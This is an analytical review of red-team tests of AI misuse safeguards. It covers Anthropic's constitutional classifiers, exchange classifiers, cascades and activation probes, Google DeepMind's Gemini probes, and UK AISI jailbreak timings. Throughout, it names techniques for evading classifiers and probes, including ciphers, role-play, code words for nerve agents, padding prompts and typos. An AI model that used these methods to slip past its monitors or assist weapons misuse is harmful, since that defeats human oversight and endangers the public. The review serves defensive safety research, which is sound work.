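Participants had to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports rewards of up to $15,000, depending on how many questions a jailbreak answered. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

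The researchers graded answers against a rubric. A language model wrote the rubric by listing technical details, such as a temperature or a piece of equipment, that recurred across several answers from a helpful-only model. A second model counted how many of these details appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for unguarded answers.

The researchers estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants worked 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The paper's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours matches the bottom of that range, which seems prudent, since people may overstate their hours.

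None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and only nine answered more than six. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens per answer, roughly a paragraph, reach the user after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have counted these cases as successes, so finding the error required an attack on the whole running system.

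The most successful reports mainly exploited the grader. Some participants replaced dangerous terms with vague ones, such as "protein" for the name of a toxin, and got general laboratory advice that contained many of the checklist items. Others asked for very long answers, which scored higher simply because of their length. The researchers concluded that their grading was weaker than their classifiers. That is plausible, but it also means that participants spent some of those thousands of hours learning to beat a checklist, so the total overstates the work that went into real jailbreaks.

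The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that strict will stop many attacks just because it refuses so much, and no company could run it for the general public. The researchers had chosen to put robustness first.

The researchers then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different setups. The helpful-only model gave a passing answer to about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. Nearly all the protection on these prompts therefore came from the classifiers.

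The paper relates such scores to actual harm by modeling a weapons project with 50 steps that must all succeed. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers, an attacker as good as the best participant gets a full answer for 60% of steps and a partial answer, which works half the time, for the rest. Under these assumptions, the classifiers make success about 100,000 times less likely, according to the paper.

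This figure depends heavily on assuming that one failed step ends the project. If the attacker could try each step twice, with a fresh chance of a full answer the second time, he would finish about 7% of the time with the classifiers and 88% without them, a thirteenfold reduction. The researchers call their model illustrative and acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors.

### A lighter version

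The second version used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers expanded the harmless list and the training data, then chose thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrong refusals. They measured those refusals on public collections of prompts.

The researchers tested this version automatically instead of paying people to attack it. They combined known jailbreaks, attacks that Anthropic staff had found, and transformations such as ciphers and translation, and discarded prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model. They built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts with techniques they had not used to augment the training data.

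Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post reports a test with 10,000 prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary refusal training, and 4.4% of the time with classifiers added. No single transformation got the model to answer all ten test questions. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Most of the extra cost came from reading prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in a sample of traffic, compared with about 600 for answers.

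A program assembled these prompts in advance, while a human attacker can study a refusal and change the next attempt, so the 4.4% figure does not measure an attacker's chance of success.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers online and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants could see whether an automated grader had passed each answer. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

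According to the *Constitutional Classifiers* post, 13,960 people tried the system, and 339 of them passed the first question. Those 339 held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days.

Anthropic judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question and rework the jailbreak for some of the other questions. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman.

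In its May safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Progress on one question did not carry over easily to the next. Even after seven answers, the eighth question took at least three more hours of active work, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

The success rate of 4 in 339 understates how often determined attackers would succeed, because most participants spent far less time than the four winners. The average participant spent about 11 hours. If the winners spent about 200 hours in total, the remaining 3,500 hours could have given at most 106 other people 33 hours each. So at least 4 in 110 of the people who worked that long succeeded, and the true share was probably higher, since many of those hours belonged to people who gave up early. But the winners' 50-hour average leaves out everyone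 who would have needed longer than the week allowed, so a typical skilled person might have needed more than 50 hours.

The grader also made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the result of 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

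Answers from the jailbreaks were usually worse than those from an unguarded model. On the sixth question, passing answers averaged 6.0 rubric points, compared with 9.6 without safeguards. On the second question, however, the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic's report describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, as the report notes, so their scores may understate what the same jailbreaks could have produced.

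In a small trial, Anthropic tested whether lost detail matters, using a different jailbreak that an expert red-teamer had developed. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

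The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group and the internet group showed no statistically significant difference, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, a modest benefit from the jailbreak could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade a model this much.

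### Checks before the May 2025 release

Before the May deployment, Anthropic ran automated tests on its release candidates, the nearly final versions of the classifiers. Some tests measured coverage, or whether the classifiers detect dangerous subject matter, and others measured robustness, or whether they still detect it when it is disguised. A test item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

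| Test set | What it measured | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge | Coverage | 64.6% |
| VCT, a public test of virology skills | Coverage | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's internal trial on planning a biological attack | Coverage | 100% |
| 10,000 prompts made by disguising 25 harmful biology questions | Robustness | 99.7% |

Anthropic did not expect to block all of WMDP or VCT. Publishing the most dangerous questions would itself be hazardous, so neither set contains the questions that concern Anthropic most. WMDP uses related but safer questions as stand-ins, and VCT leaves out some clearly hazardous material. The classifiers were meant to block help with particular attacks, and many of the test questions are not about those attacks. A score of 100% might well have meant that the classifiers were also blocking a great deal of legitimate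 virology. An expert would have to review each question in the unblocked 35% of WMDP to find out whether the classifiers should have blocked any of them.

The internal trial is much closer to the misuse Anthropic worries about. But Anthropic also built the classifiers around how it expected an attack to unfold, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that they would stop attackers who use other methods.

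About 30 of the 10,000 disguised prompts got through, a block rate of 99.7%. All 10,000 came from 25 questions and known techniques, so that rate is limited evidence about new attacks. The researchers reasonably removed disguises that made prompts too complicated for a helpful-only model to answer, but a more capable model might be able to answer some of those prompts.

Anthropic also tested the release candidates on successful attacks from its earlier bug bounty. The candidates blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This comparison favours the newer classifiers because participants had developed the attacks against an earlier version and had no chance to adapt them.

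In the bug bounty and other red-teaming before release, attackers found several methods that extracted relevant information. Most of the answers were badly degraded, though some were better. Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of these methods, including retraining the classifiers on new attacks.

### From volunteers to attackers

A company runs these tests to learn about attackers it cannot recruit as testers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions this requires. The test questions must resemble what attackers would ask. The red-teamers must be more competent, on average, than the attackers, with similar resources and good incentives. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the deployed system, apart from any that the company evaluates separately.

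Anthropic made the task easier in some respects than it would be in real life. A real attacker has no grader and would have to find out whether an answer is right by following it, which is slow and dangerous. The classifiers in the public challenge also stayed the same all week, whereas a provider can change them once it notices an attack. The 339 participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, and many of these chats presumably triggered flags that a provider could have counted against their accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest accounting for bans by letting red-teamers continue after an offence that would get them banned, but adding the time needed to get a new account to their total.

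The incentives were weaker than the top prizes suggest. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the prototype test and $55,000 for the public challenge, or about $20 and $15 per estimated hour. In May, Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who found a high-quality universal jailbreak in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from its new maximum reward of $26,000. But people who fail earn nothing, and someone with a good jailbreak might prefer to keep it or sell it elsewhere. In the prototype test, participants got paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for something better.

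Clymer and colleagues imagine the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000. The novice would probably be much worse at jailbreaking than the four winners, but wouldn't need their skill if one of them published the method. Anthropic considered this the most likely danger. It forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because it would find and fix them quickly. Even if that forecast was right, a two-month project could include six to twelve such days.

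Eight or ten questions are also a small sample of what a weapons project would require. In the prototype test, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers, and getting them would probably take longer than the challenge did, but the novice might choose a route with easier questions. Rubric points also don't measure progress towards a weapon, because the grader did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions.

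The main limitation of these tests is that people attacked different systems from the one Anthropic deployed. Anthropic used smaller classifiers in deployment and set a lower target for false positives than in the public challenge. Both changes are likely to let more attacks through, and *Constitutional Classifiers* reports experiments in which larger classifiers were consistently more robust. The 33 hours from the challenge therefore can't be treated as a minimum for the deployed system.

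Anthropic later tested a system with the same general design that was closer to what a company could run, with small classifiers and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the follow-up paper, reports that red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The red-teamers reported taking 27 hours on average, about half the average in the public challenge, though the two tests used different questions and counted hours differently.

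## Red-team tests of exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

An input classifier and an output classifier can both miss harm that is visible only when the request and answer are read together. Anthropic found such gaps when it continued to attack its first constitutional classifiers, and it published a redesign, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. The paper starts from an updated version of the old design, replaces it with an exchange classifier, and then uses a cascade and an activation probe to reduce the compute required.

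### Reading the request and the answer together

An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. It then scores the answer in batches of tokens while the main model writes, taking the prompt into account. A request that initially looked harmless can therefore trigger a block once the model begins to answer it.

Reprocessing a long prompt for every batch would take a lot of compute, so the system stores and reuses its earlier computations. The researchers needed no special training method, because a Claude Haiku 3.5 model fine-tuned as an input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But a smaller model had monitored the answers in the old design, and giving that job to Haiku increased the compute used by the safeguards by about 50%.

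### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second classifier

To reduce this cost, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first costs about a third as much to run as the second, which is fine-tuned from the newer Haiku 4.5 and decides whether to block. A flag from the first leads only to another check, so the researchers could set the first classifier's threshold low, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

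An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the average cost per exchange as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. If the second classifier costs 1 unit, the first costs 0.33 and the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The cheap first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the cost, which is also the figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

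The full cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from routing traffic. The new second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute about threefold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for routing. The formula gives 2.3 (1 divided by 0.43), so rounding or some computation outside the formula must explain the difference.

A cascade can also miss more misuse than either of its classifiers would alone. This one blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so if each independently catches 90% of harmful exchanges, the system catches 81%. When refusal training is combined with a classifier, by contrast, either one can stop a request.

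Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the weak first-stage model to classify a prompt as safe never has to get past the strong one. The first threshold therefore has to be low. The researchers set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, though that guarantees little about new attacks.

Requiring both stages of a cascade to flag an exchange removes some false alarms. In the red-team tests, a few cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, but caution that the advantage might disappear once attackers look for prompts that the first stage reliably misses.

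The first stage used 77% of the compute, so improving the second could save at most the remaining 23%. Any larger saving required a first stage that used less compute.

### Scoring the model's activations

As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

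p(harmful) = σ(z_t)

Here ψ_t is a single list of the activations from all layers at token t, W holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is again the sigmoid function. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the main model already computes. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

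Training a probe is harder than running one, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and do not show which tokens are harmful. A simple probe might give one harmless word a very high score and stop a good answer. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the scores over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Token scores were averaged over a window of 16 tokens. In an invented example, one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. The high score alone would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average, about −1.4, means a probability of 20%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 worked less well, perhaps because a long window also averages away a short harmful passage. In live use, the system instead keeps an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a single stored value.

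The other difficulty is the harmless opening of a harmful answer. If half the answers that begin "First, put on gloves" turn out to be harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate for that opening towards 50%, which could stop many innocent answers. The researchers therefore gave each position in the answer its own weight in the loss:

L = Σ w_t × L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all positions s

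L_BCE is the same binary cross-entropy as in the first constitutional classifiers, and y is the exchange's label. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

If a harmful answer has only three positions, with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe can give the gloves a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the nerve agent a high score later. If it misses the harm altogether, all the scores are low and the weight is spread across them, so the penalty stays large. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm, which suits a filter that stops an answer at the first flag.

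The researchers tested averaging and weighting on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, using only participants whose work had not been used in training. Each method reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and combining them reduced it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, which did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5.

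For this comparison, every threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers. The two text classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. Averaging the probe's score with Haiku's let through the fewest attacks. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same attacks they used for testing, which favours the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

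In the final system, the probe screens all exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.3. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score.

If the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives about 0.055 units of compute, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving in the paper. The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. It flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

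### What the red-teamers found

Participants in the bug bounty tried to make each system answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, based on the same kind of rubric grading as before. The 95% confidence intervals in the table are not from the paper. They give the range of underlying rates that fit each count, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution).

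| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Reported discovery time | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight | 150 |
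| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 33 hours on average | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 30 hours | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old system's, but the counts are too small to establish that it is safer. If both systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence that the final system is safer than the cascade is even weaker, since chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about half the time.

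Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no safer than the old design, a count that low would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. This is some evidence that the redesign as a whole improved safety, but the data give very little support for the ranking of the three newer systems.

Even these calculations are optimistic, because a red-teamer who finds one weakness may submit several attacks based on it. Queries are also a poor measure of effort. The final test involved about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so participants probably automated many of them. A script that sends thousands of useless prompts lowers the vulnerability rate without making the system safer.

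The tests also differed in ways that could favour either the attackers or the classifiers. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic gave participants free access and sample questions with grading rubrics, which should have helped them. It also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants may therefore have reported fewer partial successes, even though an attack that answers six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

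The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that this matters little for the first two systems because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is less convincing for the final system, whose probe reads the guarded model's activations.

Discovery times are also hard to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours, but that minimum comes from a single attack. The minimum across 13 attacks would probably be shorter even if the system were equally strong. The paper acknowledges that such measures depend heavily on how much red-teaming each system received.

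No participant found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. For the cascade, the paper claims only that no single jailbreak got it to answer all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's. A footnote adds that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty results alone overstate its robustness.

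Outside experts had already influenced Anthropic's designs. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how red-teamers from two government bodies that test AI models developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic responded by reworking its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

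Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the final system in 1,736 hours, but that result is still compatible with a rate of one per 580 hours of similar work. A well-funded group could pay for that much work, and a very skilled attacker might need much less time than the average participant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers do not normally repeat red-teaming, so the counts remain Anthropic's own.

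### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind encountered another problem when it trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The work informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The researchers tested the probes on long prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones had a request for an attack before, after or between the pieces of code.

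| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

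Averaging fails because the harmless code has far more tokens than the harmful request. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which is clearly suspicious. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1, the same as for harmless code. Cunningham and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their own averaging probes.

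An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others. But the weights always add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of code tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh the request.

The MultiMax probe instead takes the highest token score under each of several sets of learned weights and adds these scores up. Extra code cannot dilute a maximum, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

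The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines the two ideas by computing a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and using the highest. A single odd token is less likely to trigger it, and a short request still stands out however much code surrounds it.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Its best designs also relied on maximum scores, and the final one performed about as well as the selected probe.

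The selected probe could handle long prompts, but it still missed 26% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. Only 41 of the training examples were attacks of this kind. The probe also missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories, twice Flash's rate. It did better than Flash on a collection of known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Flash missed 8.7%.

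These differences are the reason for using both. The team's cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score and sends Flash only the prompts that score between them. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash (3% according to an appendix) and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another version beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars were wide. Attacks also made up far more of the test prompts than they would of live traffic, so the share sent to Flash could be quite different in use.

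The combined error is also a poor measure of misses, because it is a weighted average in which a wrong flag on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe could have its combined error of 2.6% and still miss a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

### Comparing the two laboratories' results

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both found that a probe can compete with a language model while using a tiny fraction of the compute, and that the two work better together. Both also averaged scores over a short stretch of text, 16 tokens at Anthropic and ten at Google DeepMind, so that neither a single token nor a whole document determines the result.

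*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), from the security company Zenity, tested how typing errors affect probes trained on the open model Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, a probe that read only the last token of each message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts. With about three ordinary typing errors per message, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. The same errors lowered the detection rate of a probe that averaged the last 16 tokens by less than one percentage point.

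The protection was weaker when errors occurred throughout the message. With a typo in every second word, the 16-token probe lost 4.5 points. David and colleagues explain that a typo strongly changes the activations at one token but has little effect ten tokens later, so averaging over a short span can compensate for one error but not for frequent ones.

The laboratories disagree more about which probe to use. Anthropic's is linear and uses activations from every layer, while Google DeepMind's uses activations from one middle layer and passes them through a small neural network first. Kramár and colleagues also tested the moving-average probe from Anthropic's earlier study. That probe missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

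That result does not show that Anthropic's 2026 probe would fail the same way, because the Google DeepMind team did not test that probe, which has the weighted loss and uses all the layers. The team also suspects that its training setup, which it had tuned for larger probes, put linear ones at a disadvantage. Its test also covered a different subject, cyberattacks, where harmless security work and ordinary programming can look very much like preparation for an attack.

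Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because an attacker has less control over a model's internal state than over its output. Google DeepMind, however, reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. People spent months' worth of working hours attacking Anthropic's complete system, but when Anthropic compared probes separately, it cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens. Google DeepMind tested prompts up to fifty times as long, but it relied on prepared and automated attacks and scored only the prompts, so its results do not show how well a probe would stop an answer midway.

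## Experiments with attackers who adapt and defenders who retrain

A classifier can block nearly every attack in a test set and still fail a month later, because the people it stops will try other methods. The provider can also change the classifier. Someone will get past almost any filter, so it is more useful to know how much effort an evasion takes and how long it keeps working than whether one exists.

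### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker can disguise the wording of a request or its answer, spread a harmful project over many requests, run a program that searches for prompts that work, or open new accounts after a ban. Each method has a drawback for the attacker. Spreading out a project requires knowing how to divide it and combine the answers, which a novice may not know. Disguising the wording makes the model's task harder, because the model has to decode the request and encode the answer as well as solve the problem.

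*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two attacks that broke up requests and disguised answers also made Claude Opus 4 less accurate. The researchers tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a public set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the milder attack and did only slightly better than chance under the harsher one.

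The gap between these results matters more than their average of about 41%, because an attacker can choose the milder attack. Small differences also compound over a long project. If someone needed ten correct answers in a row, each independently correct at the measured rate, they would be about 65 times as likely to succeed with the milder attack as with the harsher one.

A wide spread in accuracy between attacks also suggests that attackers could find better methods. Suppose they develop twenty, and the model's accuracy under them follows a bell curve around 41%. With a standard deviation of five points, the best of the twenty would leave the model at about 50% on average. With a standard deviation of 12 points, roughly that of the two tested attacks, the best would leave it at about 63%. Two attacks are far too few to estimate the real spread, but the researchers also concluded that attackers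 can probably find methods that reduce the model's ability less. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't measure how much detail a long set of instructions would retain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak that barely reduced the model's performance. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded only 10% of the time in early tests. The attacker was therefore hindered by blocked attempts rather than worse answers, so a provider can't count on a jailbreak to make a model less useful.

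OpenAI also argues that serious cyberattacks need dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if every turn requires a separate jailbreak. Whether it grows that fast depends on whether the attacker has to start over after a block. Suppose a task takes ten turns and each attempt at a turn gets through half the time. An attacker who can retry the blocked turn needs 20 attempts on average, while one who has to restart the task after every block needs 2,046. A provider can therefore make an attack take much more work by ending the session instead of refusing a single message, though an innocent user who was blocked would also lose their work. An attacker with a universal jailbreak avoids most of this extra effort.

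### How long outside experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has examined, and it records how long its experts took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published at the end of 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives a later figure for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI describes AISI's work on GPT-5.6.

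| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems in AISI's report | Biology | 10 minutes, using a method that was already public |
| System released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours, using a new method |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, with inside information about the safeguards |

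The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is about fortyfold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents it as an improvement "between model generations", but it comes from a single pair of systems. The ten-minute figure mostly reflects a known vulnerability in the earlier system. If its developer had fixed that vulnerability the week before, AISI's experts might have needed hours for that system too, and the ratio would have been much smaller.

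In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies reports that the AISI red team he leads needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from half an hour to five hours. Companies put most of their effort into protecting a few subjects, so a single time for a model can be badly misleading.

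More capable models are not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. A capable model may even be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that a smaller monitoring model cannot. This is a particular concern for providers that keep their classifiers small to reduce computing costs.

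The 2026 figures for cyber misuse are not directly comparable with the earlier figures for biology, an area that developers have defended more heavily. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which took six hours to develop, worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

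AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes between them. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, which appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks. But AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and see the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. A real attacker has none of this access and would probably take longer. The result is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.6 was easier or harder to break than GPT-5.5.

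OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met its criteria. To count, an attack had to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to use it. The firms' result is encouraging, but OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company then made changes to stop them.

Davies calls the time taken to break the safeguards a "pretty rough metric", because his team has devised more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences have improved. If the safeguards became twice as hard to break and the team twice as good at breaking them, the recorded time would not change. Safeguards that took six hours to break in 2026 could therefore be harder to break than those that took seven hours in 2025.

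A novice would need far longer than AISI's experts, but an organised group could hire similar people. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $1,400. The experience is probably harder to find than the money, since Davies's team had been doing this work for two years.

### Retraining on variants of an attack

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its classifier to recognise it. Training on one example is not enough, because the attacker can change a few words and try again. Anthropic therefore has a language model write many variations on the reported attack and adds them to the training data, a method it calls jailbreak proliferation.

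To test the method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its first constitutional classifiers and split them by date into two halves. It generated variants of attacks from the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and ran it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the data by date makes this a much better test than splitting it randomly would. Red-teamers often submit the same attack many times with small changes, so a random split would put near copies in both the training and test sets. The classifier could then score well just by recognising attacks it had already seen. A realistic test also has to withhold later attacks from training, because a provider never has next month's attacks to train on.

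The test still doesn't measure adaptation to the retrained classifier, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old system. The later prompts also came from the same red-teaming effort, probably with many of the same participants, who may have kept using techniques from the earlier half. The 0.53% therefore shows that retraining can stop attacks like those already under way, but it doesn't estimate how well a new kind of attack would work. Anthropic expects some future methods to get around this defence entirely and to require different protections.

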